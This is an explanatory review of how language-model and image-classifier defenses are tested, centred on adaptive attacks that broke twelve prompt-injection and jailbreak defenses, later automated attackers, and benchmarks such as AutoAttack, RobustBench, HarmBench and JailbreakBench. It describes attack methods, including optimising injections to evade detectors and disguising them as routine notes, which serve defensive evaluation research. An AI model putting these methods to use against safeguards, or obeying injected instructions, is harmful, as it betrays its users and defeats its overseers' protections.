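Many researchers who defend language models make the same mistake as Sabre's designers, Nasr and colleagues argued in October 2025. Some test a new defense on a fixed set of old jailbreaks or prompt injections. Others run a general attack such as GCG with little computing power and don't adapt it to the defense. In their study, later published at USENIX Security 2026, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve recent defenses, choosing an attack to suit the design of each. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

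### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

The study sorts the defenses by technique into prompting, training, filtering and secret knowledge. Most of the defenses are meant to stop prompt injections. Spotlighting marks the text that an agent may trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. StruQ and MetaSecAlign train a model on examples of injections. Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate models that flag suspicious text.

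Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the model doesn't repeat the key, the text probably contains other instructions. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with an instruction to summarize. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from an injection, because the user's request was missing from the second run.

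Only two of the twelve defenses address jailbreaks. RPO adds a prompt that its designers optimized against known jailbreaks, and circuit breakers disrupt the internal activity that produces harmful answers.

Each attacker repeatedly proposes inputs, scores the defended model's responses, and uses the promising attempts to produce new ones.

| Attacker | How it finds inputs | Defenses it attacked |
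|---|---|---|
| Gradient | GCG uses gradients to choose token swaps | RPO |
| Reinforcement learning | A language model gets five tries per session, and training then favors the kind of try that scored well | RPO, circuit breakers, StruQ, Data Sentinel |
| Search | Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier attempts, and another model scores the results from 1 to 10 | The other eight |
| People | More than 500 contestants compete online for $20,000 in prizes | Most of the same eight |

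These attacks need different kinds of access. GCG needs the model's weights. Nasr and colleagues divide black-box access into two levels, depending on whether the attacker sees the model's output probabilities or only its final output. Their reinforcement learning attack used the probabilities in its scores. Their search attack used the agent's replies and actions, and against detectors it also used the detector's confidence score. They also gave the reinforcement learning attacker the methodology section of each defense's paper.

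### Static and adaptive success rates

On HarmBench, the reinforcement learning attack succeeded on 98% of requests against RPO and 100% against circuit breakers. GCG succeeded on 96% against RPO. StruQ is meant to stop injected text from making a model print a chosen phrase, but the reinforcement learning attack made the model print it in every case. Against Data Sentinel, the attack switched the model to a different task, and the model did that task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense.

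The team tested the other eight defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent with tools such as email and calendars encounters an injection while working on a user's task. They used 80 pairs, each combining a user's task with an attacker's goal. The static attack figures come from the benchmark's standard injection, except the 2% for MetaSecAlign, which comes from that defense's own paper. Unless a column is labeled otherwise, the agent runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro. MetaSecAlign is itself a model, so it has no figure for GPT-5 Mini.

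| Defense | Static attack | Search attack | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% | – | 73% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
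| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing robustness figures across defenses, because they followed each defense's own test procedure where they could. Even on one benchmark, results depend heavily on the model. On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack failed every time, with or without a defense. Someone who tested any of these defenses on that model with the static attack would have measured a 0% success rate and might have credited the defense, although the search attack broke the undefended model 75% of the time.

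High success rates for adaptive attacks also don't prove that the defenses do nothing. Nasr and colleagues write that the prompting defenses add no robustness, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. Some of that drop may be luck, since the team ran the search only once per case and found that results vary a lot between runs. They expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too. In the human competition, MELON didn't stop every attack, but it lowered the share of successful submissions against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%.

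PIGuard was the most resistant detector, with 71% on Gemini, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. A detector that flags too much will stop some attacks by accident. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage if tuned to an acceptable false alarm rate. Many injections that got past detectors read like routine office notes, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also flag real notes.

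*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested seven of the twelve defenses on a small open model, Qwen3-4B, and also found that static attacks made them look more robust than they were.

### How much of this concerns refusal training

Most of the study applies to refusal training only by analogy. It tested only two defenses against jailbreaks, RPO and circuit breakers, and neither is ordinary refusal training. Both tests used HarmBench and included neither the search attack nor the contestants.

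The analogy between prompt injections and jailbreaks is imperfect, and the differences could make either one easier to defend against. To resist an injection, a model has to work out whose instruction it is reading. Refusing a jailbreak may be easier to learn, because the model should refuse the request whoever is asking. On the other hand, an injection has to produce one exact action to succeed, while many different answers to a dangerous question would count as harmful help.

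The testing mistake made in computer vision also occurs with language model defenses, as Derya and Sunar showed by getting past the jailbreak detector JBShield. Their attack had full access to the model, so the result is weaker evidence about chat services that hide their weights.

### Optimized injections against eight defenses

In March 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues had reached a similar result using gradients in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. Using 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of injections, they tested eight defenses on an agent built on Vicuna-7B and six of those on an agent built on Llama-3-8B. With no defense, ordinary injections succeeded 56% of the time on Vicuna and 9% on Llama. Fine-tuning Vicuna on failed injections lowered its rate to 12%. Adaptive attacks raised the rate above 50% for every defense on both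 agents.

Against detectors, the attacker had to make the agent act and also make the injection look harmless. Zhan and colleagues combined the two aims in one loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{detect}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}$ is low when the agent is likely to start the attacker's action, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{detect}}$ is low when the detector is likely to pass the text, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Carlini and Wagner used the same idea in 2017 when they combined an image classifier and its detector into one network. When the agent and its detector tokenized text differently, the attack alternated between the two objectives at each step. On Vicuna, one detector caught 61% of the ordinary injections but only 1% of the optimized ones.

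Other defenses required different changes to the attack. A filter that rejects improbable text would catch the gibberish GCG produces, so Zhan and colleagues switched to a method that produces more readable strings. Against a defense that paraphrases incoming text, they optimized an extra string to make the paraphraser reproduce the attack.

GCG did well here partly because its target was close to the real goal. For the Llama agent, the target was the opening of the command that calls the attacker's tool. A model that writes this opening has nearly carried out the attack, unlike one that only begins a harmful answer agreeably. But the comparison with undefended agents is uneven because their 56% and 9% come from ordinary injections, so the rise to over 50% combines the effects of optimizing the attack and getting around the defense.

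Gradient-based attacks are not usually the best choice against agents. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) compared GCG, a gradient-based attack, with TAP, in which one language model writes and refines attacks on another. On Qwen3-4B, TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time and GCG 24.1%. They attribute GCG's lower rate to its unstable search under a reasonable computing budget. Injections optimized on small open models also failed to transfer to GPT-5. TAP could attack GPT-5 directly, and succeeded in about 5% of single runs and in 30% of cases when it had four independent runs.

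### What further rounds add

A static attack set gives the attacker one try, so it can't learn from a refusal. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured how much difference learning makes. It has 21 scenarios, with tasks such as protecting a password or reviewing a paper fairly. The attacking model gets up to 15 rounds and remembers its earlier attempts and the replies, while the defending model starts each round afresh. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, for a total of 945 contests.

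| Defending model | Success in round 1 | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Jain and colleagues gave slightly higher 15-round figures in the conference abstract, 8.3% to 19.0%. Success was still rising at round 15, so the last column depends on how many rounds they ran.

More tries alone would have raised the success rate somewhat. The attacker succeeded in round 1 in about three of the 945 contests. If every later round had the same chance of success, it would have won about 5% of contests within 15 rounds, but it won 11.4%. Three successes are too few for a reliable estimate, so Jain and colleagues also tested the effect of memory directly on three scenarios. An attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while one without this history won none with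 the same 15 tries per contest.

The benchmark's design exaggerates the effect of further rounds, because its makers revised the scenarios partly so that attacks could succeed over several rounds. Giving the defending model no memory of the conversation also helps the attacker. In another test, the attack success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5% when the defending model had that memory, and to 14.8% when the attacker also got instructions written for a continuing conversation.

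Jain and colleagues also replayed inputs from 62 successful contests. The inputs worked again in 67.2% of trials against the model they came from, but in 11.8% of trials against the other two models. An evaluator who reused them as a static attack set on a new model would therefore miss most of what an attacker could find by attacking that model directly.

The averages hid large differences between scenarios. In a repeat with 60 contests per model, attackers got a password out of Claude 38 times, GPT-5.4 14 times and Gemini 12 times. In a fake-authority scenario, Gemini failed 47 times, GPT-5.4 once and Claude never. In a separate test, adding a paragraph that told the models to trust the main task over later additions stopped the fake-authority attacks, but the password leaked as often as before.

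### People and programs

PGD is far better than people at attacking image classifiers, but Nasr and colleagues found that people were better than an automated search attack at attacking language models. They compared the search attack with human contestants on the 29 prompt injection scenarios that both had tried. At least one contestant succeeded in every scenario, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 queries per scenario.

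This comparison favors the human contestants, because it counts a success by any of them but allows the search attack only one run per scenario. Nasr and colleagues believe that several runs would help the search considerably. Only three contestants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two contestants did worse than the search.

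By mid-2026, automated attackers had caught up with human ones, at least for prompt injections. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models. They broke every model, though success rates per attempt ranged from only 0.5% to 8.5%. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, then gave the same scenarios to automated attackers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as the target. A single attack that GPT-5.5 wrote without testing it first did about as well as the average human attack. GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, did much better. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not. They also compared GPT-Red with the average human attack, which is easier to beat than the combined efforts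 of hundreds of contestants.

By November 2026, Google DeepMind researchers thought human testers might be running out of attacks that work. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that attacks from the public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But these are transferred attacks, which people had found on other models, so the figure does not show what skilled people could do if they worked on the new models directly.

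Kurakin and colleagues built an attacker from 16 agents that share notes and see one another's best attempts. Its goal in each of 100 scenarios was a random action unrelated to the user's task, such as logging someone's blood pressure during a request about tutoring. They ran it with different models as the attacker and counted the scenarios it broke within 150 attempts:

| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon |
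|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 13% |

The two weaker attackers never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon, so testing with them alone would have suggested perfect robustness. With Argon itself as the attacker, the success rate reached 13%, and 34% when the agents had 320 attempts. The goals were mostly harmless, so these rates show how well a model ignores instructions in what it reads. The rates might be lower for harmful goals. The team also switched off the protections that Google normally places around its models.

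It is less clear that programs have overtaken people at jailbreaks. OpenAI trained GPT-Red on both jailbreaks and injections, but Wallace and colleagues compared it with people only on injections.

### Computer security or image robustness?

Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing language model defenses resembles computer security more than research on adversarial images. In computer security, automatic search works well for simple problems such as guessing passwords, but most new attacks come from experts who study one system and use software as an aid. Image researchers had an easier problem because a limit on pixel changes defined it, and gradients usually solved it once a person had adapted the attack to the defense. Some of these researchers later moved to language models and expected automated attacks to work as well there, but the attacks were less effective.

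The evidence from 2026 supports one of the conclusion's two claims better than the other. Attacks seem specific to their targets, as the replayed inputs in *Adaptive Adversaries* show. The claim that human experts find the best attacks has held up poorly. Nasr and colleagues made it only about the time of writing, and GPT-Red appeared nine months later.

Researchers can now automate attacks on language models, but they still have no counterpart to PGD, an attack they can run on almost any new vision model and expect to be strong. The best automated attackers are language models, so their strength changes with each new release. A low success rate from last year's attacker may reflect the attacker's limits.

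Nasr and colleagues ask researchers to spend time trying to break their own defenses by hand, and to release those defenses in a form that outsiders can easily query. This advice does not depend on whether people or programs are better at finding attacks.

### Is the attacker too strong?

The study assumes an attacker who has plenty of computing power and knows how the defense works. Few criminals fit this description, and a company might reasonably care more about the attackers it faces. *RAISED* (2026), which trains agents to resist injections, takes this position. It claims robustness only to injections written without reference to the defended model, and treats adaptive attacks as a separate question. *RAISED* also reports trying an adaptive attack, but the attack got no useful feedback in most settings, so the paper does not count its failure as evidence of robustness.

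Nasr and colleagues reply that they want to know whether a defense works, not how much trouble it causes an attacker. They apply Kerckhoffs' principle and assume ample computing power, so that the result reflects the strength of the defense rather than the tester's limits. They accept that some systems are secure only because breaking them would take too much computation. Good encryption, for example, cannot be broken with any existing technology, but a defense that a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours does not provide comparable security.

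The paper's own results are a better answer to the objection. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, successful search attacks took a median of between 13 and 46 queries, depending on the defense, so they used little of the large budget. Knowledge of the defense helped but was not essential. Against MELON on Llama-3.3 70B, the attack succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the defense and 95% with a full description. The contestants didn't know which defense they faced, or whether they faced one.

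A stronger reason for doubt is that the search attack had access to the agent's response to every attempt. Someone who plants an injection in an email to a stranger usually sees no response, and may not know what the stranger will ask the agent to do. Dziemian and colleagues concede that their contestants, too, knew more than most real attackers would. This doubt is weaker for jailbreaks, because the attacker is the user, who reads every reply and can try again. An adaptive attacker is therefore a more realistic threat to refusal training than to most of the defenses in the study.

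### Defenses that have held so far

Nasr and colleagues left out defenses such as CaMeL, which make an agent choose its actions before it reads any untrusted material. By design, these defenses would have stopped injections in most of the scenarios. The twelve broken defenses are therefore not a fair sample of all defenses against injections, though defenses like CaMeL suit only some tasks.

Progent, a related defense, held up in a small independent test. It checks each action an agent tries to take against a list of permissions, which a language model writes and updates. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested it on an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B. Standard injections succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An injection they then designed to persuade the language model to permit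 the attacker's action succeeded 2.6% of the time.

The lower figure is a reason to suspect that the attack was weak, since an adaptive attacker could have used the standard injection. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that disguising the instruction also made the agent less likely to follow it. They tried one kind of attack on one weak model. Progent also cut the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. Narisetty and colleagues' company builds security tools on the same principle, so it has an interest in the result.

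*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a clearer success, a defense that leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. An adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from models under nine defense setups, and every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held used ordinary code to check each response before the user saw it. Code can do this when the developer knows what the secret is, but nobody can list every harmful answer a model might give.

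Defenses that train or monitor the model itself have also had low attack success rates, but in tests by their own developers. Derya and Sunar replaced JBShield with a detector that compares refusal signals across several layers of the model. Their best attack on it succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts on GPT-5.6 in the competition's scenarios. OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so an attacker with different methods might do better. OpenAI kept several sets of GPT-Red's strongest attacks out of the training, and GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of the attacks, depending on the set.

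## Attack suites and leaderboards, for images and for language models

Researchers have to design a separate adaptive attack for each defense, so to compare fifty defenses they need a test they can run on all of them unchanged. For image classifiers, they usually use an attack suite, a set of different attacks run with fixed settings. The standard one is AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein's *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). Several benchmarks for language models serve the same purpose but use only parts of AutoAttack's design.

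### An attack that sets its own step size

Croce and Hein blamed many inflated results on how researchers used PGD, the standard gradient attack. At each step, PGD changes every pixel value by the same amount, which the researcher has to choose. The attack can keep overshooting the best image if this step size is too large, or barely change the original if it is too small. A size that suits one defense may not suit another. Croce and Hein also found that the loss usually stops rising after a few steps, so running PGD for longer does not necessarily make the attack stronger.

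Their version, Auto-PGD or APGD, starts with a step of twice the limit. At a limit of 8/255, a pixel value can therefore cross its whole allowed range, from −8 to +8, in one move. At fixed checkpoints, the program halves the step if either of these is true:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The program left the step size alone at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since.

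After halving the step size, the search restarts from the best picture found so far. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the attack explores widely at first and makes finer adjustments later. The user chooses only the number of steps. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 classifiers, using the usual loss for every attack. APGD did better than all six on 32 of the classifiers. Most of the exceptions were defenses with obfuscated gradients, on which PGD did best with a very large step size.

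AutoAttack combines two versions of APGD with two older attacks:

| Attack | Uses gradients | What it does | Budget per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Yes | Raises the usual training loss | 100 steps |
| APGD with the targeted DLR loss | Yes | Pushes the picture toward nine wrong labels, one at a time | 100 steps per label |
| FAB | Yes | Looks for the smallest change that reaches each of nine wrong labels | 100 steps per label |
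| Square Attack | No | Tries random changes and keeps those that help | 5,000 queries |

### Why rescaled scores defeat cross-entropy

Cross-entropy is the loss that most classifiers train on and most versions of PGD attack. If $z_i$ is the classifier's score for label $i$ and $p_i$ the probability computed from it, the loss for the correct label $y$ is

$$\mathrm{CE}(x, y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

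and its gradient is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(x,y) = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i$$

When the classifier is almost certain, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so all the terms are nearly zero. Computers store numbers with limited precision and may round these terms to exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to move in.

A defense can cause this without becoming any more robust. If it multiplies every score by 1,000, the highest score stays the highest, so the classifier labels each picture as it did before. But the top label's probability changes. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 it is 0.67, and with scores of 2,000, 1,000 and 0 it is so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to 1.

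Croce and Hein designed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss to be unaffected by scale. "Logits" are the scores $z$. Write $z_{(1)}$ for the highest score, $z_{(2)}$ for the second highest, and so on:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = \frac{\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The top of the fraction is the correct label's lead over its closest rival, with a minus sign. Multiplying all scores by 1,000 multiplies the top and bottom equally, so the ratio stays the same. In the example, if the top label is correct, the loss is −1/2 before the change and −1,000/2,000 after it. The gradient is the same too. The bottom has to use the third-highest score because, with the second-highest, the loss would equal −1 for every correctly classified picture and have no slope. The targeted version replaces the closest rival with a chosen wrong label $t$ and changes the bottom so that the loss still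 has a slope:

$$\frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\right)}$$

An older loss by Carlini and Wagner uses only the numerator of the DLR loss. It directly measures whether the classifier is wrong, but it still depends on the scale of the logits. In Croce and Hein's tests, attacks using it left accuracy up to 21 percentage points higher than attacks using the DLR loss on the same model, and never more than 5 points lower.

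The problem occurred in a 2019 defense called *Controlling Neural Level Sets*. The network classified 81.30% of ordinary pictures correctly and 79.67% when attacked by APGD with the cross-entropy loss, which suggests near-perfect robustness. With the targeted DLR loss, accuracy fell to 41.16%. Dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make ordinary PGD much more effective. The paper had reported 43.17% accuracy under attack, so the problem had not misled the defense's designers.

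### Results on published defenses

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. Accuracy was lower than reported for all but one model, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 for 8. For the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from an attack that used much more computation, with 180 restarts. Some papers had tested on only part of the test set, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

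For randomized defenses, they averaged 20 gradients at each step, as in EOT. In all nine tests, accuracy was lower than reported, and in seven it was lower by more than 10 points.

A model by Pang and colleagues (2020) shows how much the choice of attack can matter. It classified 93.52% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly without an attack. Accuracy was still 89.48% under APGD with cross-entropy, whose gradient vanishes because the model's scores are so far apart. Accuracy fell to 35.82% under Square Attack, and to 0% under both FAB and APGD with the targeted DLR loss. The model uses the defense that assigned each label a target point, which Tramèr and colleagues broke by hand.

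Of the four attacks, Square Attack did best on handwritten digits, and APGD with the DLR loss did best on most of the color photos. The DLR attack was also the most reliable. The accuracy it left was always less than 12 points above what the best attack in the suite left. That gap reached 89 points for APGD with the cross-entropy loss, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB.

### Worst-case scoring

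Robust accuracy requires the right answer for *every* allowed change, so a single change that fools the classifier is enough to count a picture as broken. It doesn't matter which attack found the change. If a suite has $m$ attacks and $a_k(x_i)$ is the altered picture that attack $k$ makes from picture $x_i$, the suite's estimate is therefore

$$R_{\text{suite}} = \frac{1}{n}\,\Big|\{\, i : c(a_k(x_i)) = y_i \ \text{ for every } k = 1, \dots, m \,\}\Big|$$

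Reporting the best single attack instead gives

$$R_{\text{best}} = \min_{k} \; \frac{1}{n}\,\Big|\{\, i : c(a_k(x_i)) = y_i \,\}\Big|$$

Any picture that survives all the attacks also survives the best one, so $R_{\text{suite}}$ can never be higher than $R_{\text{best}}$. Both are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy, so the suite's figure is the closer estimate. Suppose three attacks run on ten pictures that the classifier gets right without an attack:

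| Way of scoring | Pictures broken | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| Attack B | 3, 4, 5 | 70% |
| Attack C | 6 | 90% |
| Average of the three | – | 73% |
| Best single attack | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| Any attack | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 40% |

Attack C contributes as much as attack B, even though it looks nearly useless, because each breaks one picture that no other attack can. A suite therefore needs attacks that fail on different pictures. Four copies of PGD with different step counts would mostly break the same pictures.

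Worst-case scoring also changes measured results. A network by Wang and Zhang (2019) kept 29.73% accuracy under the DLR attack and 29.10% under FAB, but 26.93% under the whole suite. Averaging across attacks can be far more misleading. The model by Pang and colleagues averages 31.3% accuracy across the four attacks, although two of them reduced its accuracy to 0%. Croce and colleagues note that Carlini had criticized an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for reporting such averages.

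Worst-case scoring need not cost much, because each attack only has to run on the pictures that the previous ones failed to break.

### RobustBench

Croce and colleagues use AutoAttack as the standard test for their RobustBench leaderboard and run it themselves on each submitted network. They exclude defenses that have mostly zero gradients, use randomness, or run an optimization loop before answering, as Defense-GAN does. Such defenses often rely on obfuscated gradients, and no fixed test works well on all of them. Excluding them makes the leaderboard more reliable but leaves out many of the defenses that most need testing.

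AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness within these rules. A k-winners-take-all network had 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, but this fell to 7.40% when the leaderboard's makers gave Square Attack, the suite's gradient-free random search, 30 tries. They then added a warning that AutoAttack prints whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below the level the gradient attacks reached.

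Outsiders can submit stronger attacks for the "best known" column, and the RobustBench team calls AutoAttack and adaptive attacks complementary.

In April 2026, the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 73.71%, up from 66.56% in 2021. The top network used adversarial training with 300 million synthetic pictures. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which introduced the network, predicts that more data and computing power would raise accuracy to nearly 90% but no higher. It also estimates, from a small study with people, that the original label no longer fits about 10% of the adversarial pictures. If so, an attacker limited to 8/255 can sometimes change what a picture shows, and networks should not be expected to reach 100%.

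The second entry had a higher accuracy under AutoAttack, 75.28%. It was the same network with an added step called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. An adaptive attack using BPDA then brought it down to 73.10%, slightly below the network without MeanSparse. The same thing happened to another CIFAR-10 network and to one on RobustBench's list for CIFAR-100, a set of small photos with 100 labels:

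| Network | Best known without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top CIFAR-10 network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Another CIFAR-10 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100 network | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

With AutoAttack alone, MeanSparse would have held first place on both lists without making any of these networks more robust.

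Only four of the 98 defended networks on the CIFAR-10 list have a best-known accuracy more than one point below the AutoAttack figure. This may mean that AutoAttack is accurate for the defenses the list's rules allow. But for many entries, the two figures may agree only because nobody has tried an adaptive attack.

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, object that even simple detectors catch nearly all of AutoAttack's images at 8/255, while images from other attacks with similar success rates are much harder to detect. They also found that results on tiny CIFAR-10 images do not carry over well to larger ones, which seriously limits what we can infer about real systems from the leaderboard. Their point about detection is weaker, because RobustBench measures classifiers without detectors, and an attacker facing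 a detector would change the attack to get past it, as Carlini and Wagner did with ten detectors.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

A 2024 defense called Ensemble Everything Everywhere did well against AutoAttack but badly against an attack designed for it. It gives the network several copies of a picture at different resolutions, with random noise and other random changes, and combines predictions from several of the network's layers using a rule called CrossMax. The rule subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then does the same for each label across the layers. It then uses each label's third-highest score instead of the average, so one or two fooled layers cannot decide the answer.

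The designers of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defense had tested it with AutoAttack. They also had what looked like independent evidence that it was robust. When someone changes a blank picture until the defended network classifies it as a cat, cat features appear in the picture, as often happens with networks that really are robust. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the original attack passed only 60% of the planted-example tests designed by Zimmermann and colleagues, who require 95%. A plot of the loss around a picture was full of spikes, most of which disappeared when they switched off the defense's randomness.

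The attack they built replaces CrossMax with a plain average, finds adversarial pictures for that easier network, and then tries them on the real defense. These are the accuracies as they added each part, on 100 pictures from each set:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, with CrossMax replaced by an average | 32.6% | 22.2% |
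| The same, averaging gradients over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| The better of this attack and an adapted APGD, picture by picture | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Even plain PGD beat AutoAttack here, probably because it ran for more steps and the defense is so random. Zhang and colleagues report that AutoAttack reached a success rate of 52% on CIFAR-100 and their own adaptive attack over 85%. These rates include the 36% of pictures that the network got wrong without any attack. Of the pictures it originally got right, AutoAttack fooled it on about a quarter and the adaptive attack on almost four-fifths, so the difference between the attacks is even larger than in the reported success rates.

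The defense uses randomness, so RobustBench's rules would have kept it off the leaderboard. But designers can still run AutoAttack on such a defense themselves and publish the result.

Adaptive attacks can contain errors too. An earlier version of the evaluation by Zhang and colleagues had a bug that allowed changes up to ten times larger than the limit, and one of the defense's designers found it. The attack ran in several stages, and the code measured each stage's change against the previous stage's output instead of the original image. The corrected version saves the final images and checks them with a separate program.

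### HarmBench and JailbreakBench

A suite for language models would need attacks that fail on different requests, a score for each request based on the most successful attack, and a way for outsiders to add attacks built for a particular model. No benchmark for language models has become the equivalent of AutoAttack for classifiers, but two from 2024 came closest at the time.

Before then, researchers often chose their own harmful requests, attack settings and judges, so success rates from different papers measured different things. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024.

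HarmBench combines a list of harmful requests, code for running many published attacks, and a model trained to judge the responses. Most of these attacks generate new prompts for each model tested, just as AutoAttack generates new images for each classifier. Kaiyom and colleagues later ran HarmBench and four other benchmarks on 24 models. Researchers have often used only HarmBench's requests and measured the success of their own attacks on them. Geisler and colleagues did this with their version of GCG, and Nasr and colleagues did it with reinforcement learning.

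JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests, ten in each of ten categories that its makers drew up with OpenAI's usage policies in mind. Several of the makers had also worked on RobustBench. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024), a doctoral thesis with a chapter on the benchmark, describes how it scores attacks. Llama-3-70B judges the responses, and the benchmark reports each attack's success rate and the average number of queries and tokens it used. Query and token counts are useful because a jailbreak that takes ten tries is a bigger problem than one that takes ten thousand. PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request, found a successful jailbreak in an average of 34 seconds, at an average cost of about three cents.

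Both collections include gradient attacks, prompts written by other language models, and templates that people had shared online. On a closed model, however, an evaluator can run only the black-box attacks. GCG needs a model's weights, so Robey could report direct GCG results for only two open models, Vicuna and Llama-2. With image defenses, by contrast, AutoAttack's creators could ask the designers for the network.

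Both benchmarks publish a success rate for each attack, which is better than an average but is not worst-case scoring. An average can be far below the worst case. In the tests of circuit breakers on Mistral-7B, for example, the average success rate over ten attack settings was 9.8%, but PAIR alone reached 23.3%. An attacker who could use any of the ten would succeed on at least 23.3% of requests, and probably more.

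Worst-case scoring is also harder to get right for text. A classifier's wrong label is certain, but a judge sometimes calls a harmless response harmful. Suppose that it does so 1% of the time and that a suite has ten attacks. If the errors are independent, a model that never gives harmful help would still appear to fail on

$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%$$

of requests. Each added attack raises the figure, so an evaluator who counts a request as broken by any attack needs a better judge, or needs people to check the successes.

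JailbreakBench is an open benchmark that also accepts new attacks and defenses from outside contributors. This matters because existing attacks can miss weaknesses that an adaptive attack exposes, as they did with circuit breakers.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

On December 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, launched a safety index covering 56 of them. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines four public evaluations with a new one, AA-Safety-Adversarial, which tests whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as child abuse, self-harm and mass-casualty weapons.

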